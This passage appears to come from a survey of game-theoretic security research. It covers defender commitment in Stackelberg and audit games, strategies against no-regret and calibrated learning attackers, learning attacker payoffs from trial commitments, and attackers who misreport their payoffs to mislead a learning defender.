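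In Baliga and colleagues' model, the defender sees a signal that may point to an attack, but the signal can be a false alarm or implicate the wrong party. Retaliation benefits the defender if it hits the guilty party and harms the defender if it hits an innocent one. A defender who decides after the event can no longer deter the attack, so it retaliates only if it is sure enough of its target. Baliga and colleagues prove that if the defender can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, no attacker attacks more often than it would without that commitment.

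Commitment does not mean retaliating more after every signal. In one of their examples, a single attacker has an opportunity to attack half the time. An attack is worth 1/4 or 1 to the attacker, with equal chances, and retaliation costs it 1. The defender loses 1 from an attack. Correct retaliation brings it 1/5 or 3/5, again with equal chances, and it gets 1 less than this if the target is innocent. The signals have these probabilities:

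| | No signal | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Attack** | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker takes every opportunity. With commitment, the defender never retaliates after the weak signal and does so three quarters of the time after the strong one. An attacker who values the attack at 1/4 then refrains, and the overall chance of an attack falls from 1/2 to 1/4. (The 1998 case shows why the weak signal deserves caution, but here the reason for ignoring it is stronger: it is equally likely with and without an attack, so retaliating after it deters nobody.)

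The strong signal is different because an attack raises its probability by 1/3, so a 3/4 chance of retaliation adds 1/4 to the attacker's expected punishment, which is just enough to deter the less eager attacker. Because attacks are then rarer, the share of strong signals that are false alarms rises from a quarter without commitment to half with it. The defender must still retaliate after many strong signals, although it would often rather not. Even so, its expected loss falls from 0.425 to about 0.256.

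Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender should aim its additional threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. An attacker is easy to deter if the defender can readily identify its attacks and a slightly higher risk of retaliation would dissuade it. They therefore criticise the narrower focus on Russia and China in the US Department of Defense's 2018 cyber strategy. They also question a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, because a server's location is weak evidence of who is using it.

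### Attackers who gain new capabilities

All these results assume a fixed list of possible actions. If an attacker gains an action that is not on the list, a committed defender may be bound to a policy designed without that action in mind, while an adaptive defender can change its response.

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) measured how much damage new attacker actions can do in a simulated company network. The attacker tries to disrupt a critical service, and the defender monitors machines, sets up decoys and restores compromised systems. Software defenders had learned their policies by trial and error against two scripted attackers. The researchers then gave attackers two new actions, flooding machines with traffic and a stealthy break-in that the defender's monitoring detects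 10% of the time instead of 95%. They trained new attackers against the old defenders, then retrained one defender, called KEEP, against the new attackers.

The table gives KEEP's average score in each setting, where scores closer to zero are better. The percentages are the share of time the attacker was disrupting the service.

| New attacker actions | Old policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
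| None | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) |
| Flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) |
| Stealthy break-in | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) |
| Both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) |

Retraining lowered KEEP's scores against the original attackers only slightly. With both new actions available, its score fell from −14.9 to −21.2 against one script and from −16.8 to −18.8 against the other.

The experiment compares an outdated policy with an updated one, and KEEP followed a fixed policy in both cases, so it does not test commitment against deciding afresh each round. A defender who had promised never to change the old policy would clearly have suffered. However, the comparison favours the updated policy, because the attackers had trained against the old one and could not adjust to the new one. An attacker who kept learning might win back part of what it lost.

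Potteiger and colleagues also tested the defender that had won a competition on this network. It switches between two policies depending on which scripted attacker it seems to face. Even without new actions, an attacker trained against this defender disrupted the service 66% of the time. The defender's designers had prepared it for two particular attackers, not for one that would look for its weaknesses. Calculating a Stackelberg commitment guards against that mistake, at least for the actions included in the calculation.

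### Fixing a policy for a stated period

A defender can commit to a policy for a stated period and then revise it. In the audit game, short periods do not reduce the defender's payoff. Ten successive commitments of ten rounds each earn the defender 25 apiece, or 250 in total. Even a new commitment every round would earn 2.5 per round, as long as it bound the defender before the attacker moved.

Policies that rely on later rewards need longer commitments. Under the policy with 49 unguarded rounds, the attacker refrains because it expects the 51 inspections that follow, each of which gives it a payoff of 1. If the defender could revise the policy after round 49, it would cancel those inspections, and an attacker who foresaw this would attack at once. The commitment must therefore last at least until the defender has delivered the promised rewards. If the defender does not announce its policy,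 the commitment must also allow time for attackers to learn the policy from experience.

Longer periods between revisions increase the harm from surprises. Suppose that in each round of the audit game there is a 1% chance that the attacker discovers how to evade inspections, after which it attacks every time. The defender then gets 0.5 a round if it keeps inspecting half the time and would get 1 if it stopped, so it loses 0.5 for every round of delay. Suppose it also loses 5 each time it revises its policy. With a period of *m* rounds, the average loss per round is roughly 5/*m* from revisions plus 0.01 × 0.5 × *m*/2 from delays. The total is lowest when *m* is about 45. If surprises were four times as frequent, the best period would be about half as long.

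The policy can also allow early revision on stated grounds, such as evidence that attackers have evaded inspection. The defender has to define these grounds narrowly, because it always has something to gain by skipping an inspection and could use a vague exception to do so whenever it liked. If revision dates are fixed, an attacker who finds a new method shortly before a revision may wait until the new policy is in force and then use the method for a full period. The defender can make this harder by drawing the revision dates at random.

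## Attackers who learn the policy from their own results

An attacker that never sees the defender's policy can still learn to respond to it by tracking which of its own actions do badly against the policy. How close the attacker comes to a best response depends on how it learns.

### Regret and swap regret

Suppose a game lasts *T* rounds. Let *r*ₜ(*b*) be what the attacker would have earned in round *t* from action *b*, given what the defender did, and let *b*ₜ be the action it took. The attacker's regret is the amount by which the best single action would have beaten its actual choices:

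regret = max over *b* of Σ *r*ₜ(*b*) − Σ *r*ₜ(*b*ₜ).

Whatever the defender does, a no-regret learner's expected regret is o(*T*), meaning that it becomes negligible compared with the number of rounds *T* as *T* grows. Some no-regret methods use only the payoffs of actions the learner has tried, so they suit a burglar who learns nothing about the houses he doesn't break into.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It compares the attacker's choices with what it would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was used, with some other action:

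swap regret = max over π of Σ *r*ₜ(π(*b*ₜ)) − Σ *r*ₜ(*b*ₜ),

where the rule π names a replacement for each action, which may be the action itself. A burglar has swap regret if, on the nights he went to the harbour, he would have done better at the station, even if no single place would have been better every night.

Many common learning methods favour the action with the best record. Let *S*ₜ(*b*) be the total that action *b* would have earned up to round *t*. A learner is mean-based if it chooses *b* with probability at most γ whenever *S*ₜ(*b*) < *S*ₜ(*b*′) − γ*T* for some other action *b*′, where *T* is the number of rounds and γ shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. One example is multiplicative weights, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η*S*ₜ(*b*)). The learning rate η sets how strongly the learner reacts to past payoffs. If η is 0.1 and one of two actions is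 30 points ahead, the learner chooses it about 95% of the time.

### What a fixed policy guarantees

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed that a defender can get close to its Stackelberg value *V* per round on average without knowing which no-regret method the attacker uses. For any ε > 0, the defender can guarantee an expected total of at least (*V* − ε)*T* − o(*T*) over *T* rounds by playing the same mixed strategy in every round.

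The best commitment usually leaves the attacker indifferent, and an indifferent attacker has no regret whichever action it takes. The proof handles this by changing the commitment slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers the response the defender wants. Let α be the best commitment and *b* that response. Suppose that no other action of the attacker, and no lottery over its other actions, does at least as well for it as *b* against everything the defender can do. Then some mix α′ makes *b* strictly the best response, by a margin κ. The defender plays α with weight 1 − δ and α′ with weight δ. Every other action now earns the attacker at least δκ less than *b* on average, so an attacker with regret *R* can take other actions in at most *R*/(δκ) rounds. The defender gives up an amount per round proportional to δ, which it can make as small as it likes if the game is long enough.

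In the audit game, the defender tilts the mix by inspecting slightly more than half the time. Suppose it inspects with probability 0.6 for 10,000 rounds, against an attacker whose regret is at most 100. Attacking costs the attacker 0.2 a round compared with refraining, so it attacks at most 500 times on average. Each attack lowers the defender's payoff by 2, which leaves an average of at least 2.4 − 0.1 = 2.3. Other cases work out as follows:

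| Inspection probability | Guaranteed average over 10,000 rounds (regret at most 100) | Guaranteed average over 1,000,000 rounds (regret at most 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.49 | 2.39 |
| 0.53 | 2.14 | 2.44 |
| 0.6 | 2.30 | 2.39 |

A probability of 0.51 is enough to deter an attacker who knows the policy. An attacker who is still learning it may take thousands of rounds to notice such a small difference, so the defender needs a wider margin in a shorter game.

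The guarantee can fail if no adjustment to the policy makes the response the defender wants strictly best for the attacker, as with the two identical buildings that a guard can only cover together.

### When changing the policy gains nothing

Deng and colleagues proved that in three cases a defender who knows that the attacker is learning cannot get more than *VT* + o(*T*), even if it changes its behaviour over time and reacts to everything the attacker does.

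- **Constant-sum games.** The two payoffs always add up to the same number. A no-regret attacker earns almost as much as the best single response to the defender's average mix over the whole game, and this leaves the defender with at most its maximin value, which in these games equals *V*.
- **Attackers with no swap regret.** Take all the rounds in which the attacker chose a particular action, and average the defender's mix over them. The attacker's action must be very nearly a best response to that average, or replacing it would have paid. By definition, the defender cannot get more than *V* when the attacker best-responds to its mix.
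- **Attackers with two actions.** There are only three ways to swap two actions: always use the first, always use the second, or exchange them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so an attacker with no regret has no swap regret either.

The audit game belongs to the last group. Suppose the defender faces a mean-based attacker and inspects in each of the first 50 rounds and in none of the last 50. After 50 rounds, refraining has a record of 50 and attacking a record of 0. Attacking would earn 1 a round from then on, but its record would catch up only at the end. Apart from a few rounds at the start and finish, when the records are close, the attacker always refrains. The defender gets 2 a round in the first half and 3 in the second, for an average of 2.5. Inspecting at random half the time gives the same average without relying on the attacker's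 long memory. An attacker who knew about the switch would attack in all of the last 50 rounds and cut the defender's average to 1.5.

These limits apply in the long run. For shorter games, *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that the defender's average payoff is at most what it could get from an attacker whose responses fall short of optimal by the attacker's average swap regret. In the audit game, an attacker who tolerates an average loss of 0.01 will still refrain if the defender inspects 49.5% of the time, which gives the defender 2.505. The defender can gain more in other games, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which its advantage over *V* disappears very slowly.

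### Exploiting a long memory

When the attacker has three actions, the defender can gain by changing policy. Deng and colleagues constructed the following game, in which the defender picks the row and each cell lists the defender's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for a small positive number that depends on the learner in their version.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
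| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The defender would like to play Bottom while the attacker plays Right. But if the defender plays Bottom more than half the time, the attacker's best response is Mid, and the defender loses 2. If the defender plays Bottom half the time or less, neither Left nor Right gives the defender more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the defender plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against an attacker who always takes the action with the best record. The records develop like this:

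| After round | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker plays Left until about round 550 and Right after that. Mid would earn the attacker 1 in every round of the second half, but its earlier losses would keep its total payoff below zero until the end. The defender gets nothing for 550 rounds and 2 a round for the remaining 450, an average of 0.9. The average approaches 1 as the 0.1 in the table shrinks and the game gets longer.

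This attacker has no regret in the ordinary sense, because it earned a total of 0 and no single action played throughout would have earned more. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned that much more by playing Mid every time it played Right. An attacker that keeps its swap regret low would move to Mid soon after the switch, and the defender would then lose 2 a round for most of the second half. Against that attacker, the defender would average close to −1 a round, whereas playing Top throughout would have guaranteed 0.

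An attacker can avoid such manipulation only by keeping its swap regret low. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved that if a learning method can suffer swap regret *R*, an opponent can earn at least *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg total in some game. They built the game around the method's weakness, so a defender may not be able to exploit the method in the game it actually faces.

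Attackers may have private types, such as different aims that the defender cannot see. An attacker who keeps swap regret low for each type separately can still be manipulated. Mansour and colleagues define a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, and keeping it low prevents this manipulation. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), a learner with a budget cannot guarantee low regret against every opponent, although it can against one whose behaviour stays fixed.

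None of these theorems establishes how smugglers or burglars actually learn. A fixed policy is useful because the defender doesn't need to know how the attacker learns, as long as the attacker's regret is low, whereas exploiting a learner requires knowing a good deal about its memory.

### How hard it is to find the best exploitation

Against a mean-based attacker, the defender's problem is like choosing a route through the space of the attacker's possible records. Each defender action moves the records in a known direction, and the attacker's choice depends on which record is highest. Deng and colleagues showed that the best fixed sequence of mixes is the best route through this space, but left open how to find it.

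In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) found that in zero-sum games, a constant mix of actions is optimal against an attacker who learns by a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. Over a game of length *T*, the defender's total payoff exceeds *T* times the value of the game by at most ln(*m*)/η, where *m* is the number of attacker actions and η is the learning rate. With ten actions and a learning rate of 0.01, the excess is at most about 230, however long the game lasts.

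Other games are much harder. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, showed that no efficient method can always find a nearly optimal sequence of actions against multiplicative weights, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). The shortfall is proportional to *T*, so the average shortfall per round does not shrink as games get longer. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this result to a broad class of mean-based learners. The problem remains hard even if the defender may use a lottery in every round and only has to match the best sequence without lotteries.

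The proof turns a known hard problem into a game. The problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. In the game, each point corresponds to an attacker action. The defender can spend rounds building up that action's record, then collect rewards while the record wears down. If the defender has already done this for a linked point, the attacker switches to another action and the defender earns nothing. A good sequence of defender actions therefore reveals a large set of unlinked points.

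These are worst cases, with many actions and precisely chosen payoffs. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem easier, and Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman list efficient methods for special cases, such as learners with a short memory. Still, the best commitment is much easier to compute. A defender who knows the payoffs can find the best fixed mix by solving a few linear programs, and *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) confirms that nothing else does better in the long run against an attacker with low swap regret.

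### Attackers who forecast the defence

An attacker may forecast the defender's mix in each round and best-respond to that forecast, instead of comparing past payoffs. Its forecasts are calibrated if they match what happens on average. For example, if the attacker is calibrated, the defender inspects in about 30% of the rounds for which the attacker forecasts a 30% chance of inspection.

Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, use a weaker requirement. They group rounds by the action the attacker took in response to its forecast, and require only that the average forecast in each group match the defender's average mix in that group. They prove that the defender's long-run average payoff against such an attacker cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. They also give a method for reaching that value, even if the defender must learn the attacker's payoffs during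 play, provided that a wide enough range of mixes induces the response the defender wants.

The three-action game shows why calibration protects the attacker. Right is a best response only when the forecast chance of Bottom is 1/2 or less. So if the attacker is calibrated, the defender plays Bottom in at most about half the rounds when the attacker plays Right, and averages at most 0 in those rounds. The attacker in the earlier example kept playing Right through 450 rounds in which the defender played only Bottom, which a calibrated attacker would not do. Haghtalab and colleagues show that calibration in their sense always implies low swap regret.

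### Several learners at once

The guarantee for a fixed policy can fail when the defender faces two or more attackers whose payoffs depend on each other's choices. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives two counterexamples, which can be read as stories about two gangs. Each gang chooses the East or West district and earns 1 if both choose the same one, and 0 otherwise. The defender has only one action, so it cannot influence where the gangs go.

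In one version, the defender gets 1 if both gangs are in the West and 0 if both are in the East. The Stackelberg value is 1, on the assumption that the gangs settle on the equilibrium the defender prefers. But if both gangs start in the East, neither has a reason to leave, so they stay there with no regret and the defender gets 0 in every round.

In the other version, the prediction is based on the worst equilibrium for the defender that the gangs could choose, and the defender still does worse than predicted. The defender gets 0 when the gangs meet, 1 when the first gang is in the East and the second in the West, and −1 when they are the other way round. Every Nash equilibrium between the gangs gives the defender 0. D'Andrea constructs no-regret methods that lead the gangs through a three-round cycle in which both go East, then both go West, then the first goes West and the second East.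 Each gang earns 1 in two rounds out of three and would not have earned more by staying in one district, while the defender averages −1/3.

The cycle is a correlated equilibrium, in which the gangs' shared history coordinates them as a mediator would. D'Andrea proved that a defender can still guarantee approximately the *correlated Stackelberg value*, the most it can get from a fixed mix if the attackers respond with whichever correlated equilibrium is worst for the defender. This requires each attacker to have low regret over each set of rounds in which it took the same action, as an attacker with low swap regret does.

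The problem comes from the attackers' effect on each other, not from their number. If each smuggler's profit depends only on its own choice and the defender's, its regret limits how often it departs from its best response. The defender then needs one mix that makes the response it wants strictly best for every smuggler. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) studies the harder case, in which one strategic player faces several learners who affect one another.

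### Acting on predicted payoffs

A defender must know the attacker's payoffs to compute the best mix, but it may have only a prediction of them. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a defender can benefit from a good prediction without suffering from a bad one. The defender can also look for the best mix by trial and error, but *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) showed that, against a mean-based attacker, the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions in some games.

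If each side has two actions, the defender can easily test the prediction by inspecting at rates just below and just above the predicted threshold. Suppose the predicted deterrence threshold in the audit game is an inspection probability of 0.5. The defender inspects with probability 0.45 for a while and then with 0.55. If the attacker attacks in the first period and refrains in the second, the threshold lies between the two probabilities, and the defender can rely on the prediction. The periods must be long enough for the attacker to settle on a response, so the test works only if the attacker's regret is low over shorter stretches as well as over the whole game.

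Handina and colleagues proved that in larger games, no method can guarantee, against every no-regret attacker, both a payoff close to the Stackelberg value whenever the prediction is nearly right and no regret whenever it is wrong. An attacker can respond for a time as if it had different payoffs, so the defender cannot tell whether the prediction is bad or the attacker is pretending. Even against a less devious attacker, checking a prediction in some games takes about as many rounds as finding the best mix without a prediction.

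No regret is a questionable aim for a defender. In the audit game, skipping an inspection always gains the defender 1, so a defender with no regret almost never inspects. A learning attacker responds by attacking, and the defender ends up with 1 a round, as in the Nash equilibrium. A defender who inspects half the time averages 2.5 a round but has a regret of 0.5 per round. Low regret protects a player against an opponent whose behaviour it cannot influence, but commitment helps the defender because it influences the attacker.

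Handina and colleagues therefore propose a more modest rule. The defender runs an ordinary no-regret method for a set period, then plays the mix that the prediction recommends for an equal period, and keeps that mix if it earned clearly more. Otherwise, the defender tries the no-regret method again before choosing between them. If the attacker's regret is low over each period, the defender's expected payoff is at least as high as in some long-run pattern that two no-regret learners could settle into. In the audit game, this guarantees an expected payoff of only about 1.

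They tested the rule in a simulated contest between park rangers and poachers, using tracking data on African elephants from April to September 2011. The park was a grid of nine cells, with six elephants in one cell, one in each of two others and none in the rest. If the poacher and ranger chose the same cell, the poacher lost 2 and the ranger gained the number of elephants there. If they chose different cells, the poacher gained the number of elephants in its own cell and the ranger lost the same number. The simulated poacher used a method with low swap regret.

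The correct recommendation was to guard the large herd with probability 13/19 and each single elephant with probability 3/19. The incorrect one was to always guard the herd, which would send the poacher to the single elephants. The rule used the correct recommendation and fell back on the no-regret method when given the incorrect one. The test was small, with one map and an artificial poacher.

The correct recommendation also leaves the poacher indifferent, because it earns 10/19 on average from the herd or from either single elephant. The ranger gains about 2.2 if the poacher goes to the herd, where it will probably be caught, and loses about 0.7 if it goes elsewhere. A no-regret poacher could do either. Guarding the herd with probability 0.67 and each single elephant with probability 0.165 makes the herd the poacher's strictly best choice, by about 0.13, and still gives the ranger about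 2.0.

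## Defenders who learn the attacker's aims, and attackers who mislead them

A defender who misjudges the attacker's payoffs may choose the wrong commitment. Suppose that in the audit game an uninspected attack were worth 2 to the attacker instead of 1. The attacker would then compare 2(1 − *p*) with *p*, and the defender would have to inspect two thirds of the time to deter it. If the defender still inspected half the time, the attacker would attack in every round and the defender would average 0.5 instead of the 2⅓ it would get from the right commitment. The defender loses less by overestimating the attacker's payoff, since inspecting two thirds of the time against the original attacker gives it 2⅓ instead of 2.5.

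### Learning by trial commitments

In a repeated game, the defender can try out different commitments and watch how the attacker responds. Suppose that the attacker sees the inspection probability in each round and chooses its best response for that round alone. Against the attacker who values an attack at 2, the defender can halve the range of possible thresholds with every trial:

| Inspection probability tried | Response | Range left for the threshold |
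|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | attack | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | refrain | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | attack | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 0.6875 | refrain | 0.625 to 0.6875 |
| 0.65625 | attack | 0.65625 to 0.6875 |

The defender can now commit to 0.6875 and get 2.31, about 0.02 below the best possible payoff. If it knows that the threshold is a fraction with a denominator of 10 or less, it can conclude that the threshold is exactly 2/3, the only such fraction left in the range.

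When the defender has more than two actions, its possible mixes form a space with several dimensions. The attacker's payoffs divide this space into regions, one for each response the attacker might choose. Two responses *a* and *b* are equally good for the attacker where the sum over *d* of *p*(*d*) × [*A*(*d*, *a*) − *A*(*d*, *b*)] is zero, so the boundaries between regions are flat. Once the defender knows the boundaries, it can solve the linear programs to find the best commitment. At least one best commitment always lies at a corner of a region.

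Joshua Letchford, Vincent Conitzer and Kamesh Munagala published the first method for this problem in 2009. It starts with two mixes that draw different responses and repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches a boundary where the attacker's response changes. It then searches along other short lines nearby until it has enough points to determine the whole boundary. In the worst case, the number of trials grows exponentially with both the number of defender actions and the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs. Binghui Peng and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on bits in 2019, but also proved that exponential growth is unavoidable when both sides have many actions.

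*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) showed that Peng's method can fail in some games, and that it relies on an indifferent attacker choosing whichever response the method needs. The paper's own method does not need this assumption. It works on one attacker action at a time, starting with an overestimate of the region where the attacker chooses that action, and tests a mix just inside each corner. If the attacker responds with a different action, the estimate is missing a boundary, and the method searches for it. When every corner passes, the region is complete.

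With *m* defender actions, *n* attacker actions, payoffs of *L* bits and an accepted failure probability ζ, the number of trials is at most about

*n*² × [*m*⁷ × *L* × log(1/ζ) + *C*(*m* + *n*, *m*)],

ignoring constants and smaller factors. Here *C*(*m* + *n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* items from *m* + *n*. The bound is manageable if one side has only a few actions, but with 20 actions on each side, *C*(40, 20) alone is about 138 billion.

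Learning is much easier in security games. Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia studied this problem in 2014, and by 2019 the best method needed a number of trials proportional to *n*³ for *n* targets. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to roughly *n*. For 100 targets, that reduces the number of trials from a million to a hundred, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

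The saving is possible because each attack gives the defender information about the best coverage. If guards can cover any target, the best coverage holds the attacker's payoff as low as possible. If the attacker strikes the harbour under a trial coverage, the best coverage must protect the harbour at least as heavily as the trial did. Otherwise, striking the harbour under the best coverage would give the attacker more than striking any target did under the trial. Each attack therefore rules out every coverage that protects the struck target less, so the defender can run a single search where earlier methods ran one for each target.

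### Attackers who differ from round to round

A defender may face a different attacker each round, and attackers may be of several types with different payoffs. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, assume that the attacker's type is random each round and that the defender knows neither the possible types nor how common they are. They measure the defender's regret, which here means how much less it earns than the best fixed commitment would have.

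If the defender sees only the attackers' actions, its regret can be very large. Bollini and colleagues construct about 2^(2*L*) games. In each game, the defender earns something only if its mix falls in one small region. Outside that region, it sees the same behaviour whichever game it is playing, so it has to try the regions one by one. With 32-bit payoffs (*L* = 32), the regret is on the order of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

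The problem becomes manageable if the defender learns each attacker's type after the round, for example because the police catch the burglar. Bollini and colleagues give a method for this case whose regret grows in proportion to √*T* over *T* rounds, for a fixed number of defender actions. The defender estimates how common each type is, maps the regions for the common types, discards clearly inferior commitments, and repeats with half the tolerance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is about 0.01 per round.

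Attackers can also vary in how many targets they hit at once, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call attack intensity in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*. In their model, the number of attackers, their types and their intensities can change arbitrarily from round to round. The defender knows every type's payoffs but not which attackers are coming. The defender's regret grows in proportion to √*T* even if it sees only the total number of attacks on each target, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues prove that no method makes it grow more slowly. The defender can learn about coverages it has not tried because the payoff from any coverage is a known combination of the payoffs from a small set of others.

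Chen and colleagues also found that a defender who learns in the obvious way, by always playing the coverage that would have done best so far, is predictable. Someone who chooses the sequence of attackers to exploit this can make the defender's regret grow in proportion to *T*. Adding random noise to the record of past attacks before each choice solves the problem.

Trial commitments are harder to interpret if attackers respond to the defender's reputation as well as to its current mix. *Responding to Promises* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2024) models attackers who respond to a weighted average of the last *B* commitments and who are more likely to choose better actions, but don't always choose the best one. The defender's regret over *T* rounds is then at most proportional to √(*BT*), so the bound is five times as large for a memory of 25 rounds as for a memory of one.

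### Misleading a learning defender

None of these attackers tries to influence what the defender learns. But an attacker who expects the defender to learn from its responses may respond as if it had different payoffs.

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either and nothing from a failed one. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if it meets the guard. It can lead the defender to a worse coverage by pretending that A is worth only 1:

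| | Truthful attacker | Attacker who pretends A is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage of A and B** | 3/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| **Target attacked** | A | A |
| **Attacker's true average payoff** | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| **Defender's average payoff** | −0.25 | −0.5 |

In both cases, the coverage makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker the defender believes it faces, and ties go to A.

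Suppose the defender, while searching for the best policy, tries covering A 60% of the time and B 40%. A truthful attacker would strike A, for an average of 1.2. An attacker pretending to value the targets equally misleads the search by striking B, for an average of 0.6. It gives up 0.6 in that round, but gains an extra 0.75 in every round once the defender has settled on equal coverage.

The false payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's, so the attacker is posing as the opponent in a zero-sum game. Gan and colleagues prove that in a security game, the attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to play its maximin strategy. Posing as a zero-sum opponent achieves this if the maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none complete protection. The defender could have computed that strategy from its own payoffs, so it learns nothing useful from observing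 the attacker.

This is because the defender always expects at least its maximin value from the commitment it learns, so it gives the target it expects to be attacked at least the coverage that value requires. The maximin strategy gives every target only this minimum, or no coverage if the target needs no protection, and the attacker can then strike whichever target it likes best.

Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker never stops pretending, so the defender cannot distinguish it from an attacker who really has the false payoffs. They also ignore what both sides gain and lose during the learning stage, which is reasonable only if the defender uses the learned coverage for a long time.

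The same trick works in the audit game. Suppose the attacker behaves as though only inspection every time would deter it. The defender then inspects every time and gets 2 instead of 2.5, while the attacker gets 1 instead of 0.5. The attacker would also get 1 by pretending that nothing could deter it, because the defender would then stop inspecting and get 1, as in the Nash equilibrium.

Outside security games, posing as a zero-sum opponent is not always the attacker's best lie. Georgios Birmpas and colleagues showed in 2021 that the attacker can steer a learning defender to any outcome that gives the defender at least its maximin value. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the attacker can find the best lie without knowing the defender's payoffs, by testing different false payoffs and watching the defender's commitments. The number of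 tests grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The method works only if the defender treats each test as coming from a new opponent, which is realistic for a customer who opens many accounts with an online shop, but less so for a smuggler whom customs officers already know.

### Committing to how the defender will use what it learns

The attacker's lie works because the defender automatically plays the best commitment against the attacker it seems to face. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit in advance to a rule that assigns a coverage to each type it might infer. The attacker knows this rule and chooses which type to imitate.

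Suppose the attacker in the two-target example has one of two types. Either it values A at 3, or it values both targets at 1. The defender could announce this rule:

- If the attacker seems to value A at 3, cover A with probability 0.74 and B with probability 0.26.
- If the attacker seems to value the targets equally, cover A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49.

An attacker who values A at 3 and responds truthfully will strike A and average 0.78. If it imitates the other type, it has to strike B as that type would, and averages only 0.51. An attacker who values the targets equally also does best by responding truthfully. It averages 0.51 from striking B, but would average only 0.26 from striking A under the coverage used against the first type. The defender averages −0.26 against the first type and −0.51 against the second, both within 0.01 of what it could get if it knew the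 type.

The rule depends on the attacker keeping up its imitation. If an attacker who valued A at 3 obtained the equal coverage and then struck A, it would average 1.47. The defender would immediately know that something was wrong, so a complete policy would also specify how the defender responds.

Gan and colleagues measure a policy by its efficiency. For each attacker type, they divide the defender's payoff under the policy by what the defender would get if that type were truthful, after shifting all payoffs so that none is negative. The lowest of these ratios is the policy's efficiency. In the example, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs gives ratios of 0.74/0.75 and 0.49/0.5, for an efficiency of 0.98. Ignoring the possibility of lies gives an efficiency of 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. The defender's worst payoff would be a poor measure, because under any policy the defender can get no more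 than the maximin value against a true zero-sum opponent.

For a finite list of attacker types, they give a method for finding the most efficient policy in time polynomial in the numbers of targets, guards and types. Under this policy, every attacker on the list does best by being truthful. The guarantee covers only types on the list, and a longer list gives the attacker more types to imitate.

For an unlimited or unknown set of types, they suggest a rougher approach. When the inferred type would be indifferent between several targets, the defender makes small random changes in coverage to steer the attack to one of them, favouring targets where an attack does the defender less harm. The choice of target matters to an attacker imitating that type, though not to one that really is indifferent. In the two-target example, an attacker who pretended to value the targets equally would have to strike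 B half the time, which lowers its average from 1.5 to 1. It would still get only 0.75 by being truthful, so in this example the approach reduces the reward for lying but doesn't remove it.

In randomly generated games with 100 attacker types, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation unless the list included the zero-sum type. When Gan and colleagues added that type, the defender's efficiency fell sharply, though the best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. The danger therefore depends on whether the defender would believe an opponent is zero-sum, as most defenders would.

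### Deception in short games

In a short game, the attacker has few rounds to benefit from deceiving the defender. *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied games of two or three rounds without commitment. The defender starts with a probability for each attacker type and updates it after every attack, and each side anticipates the other's reasoning. The experiments averaged results over 220 random games for each setting and counted how often the attacker chose a target that was not its best choice for that round.

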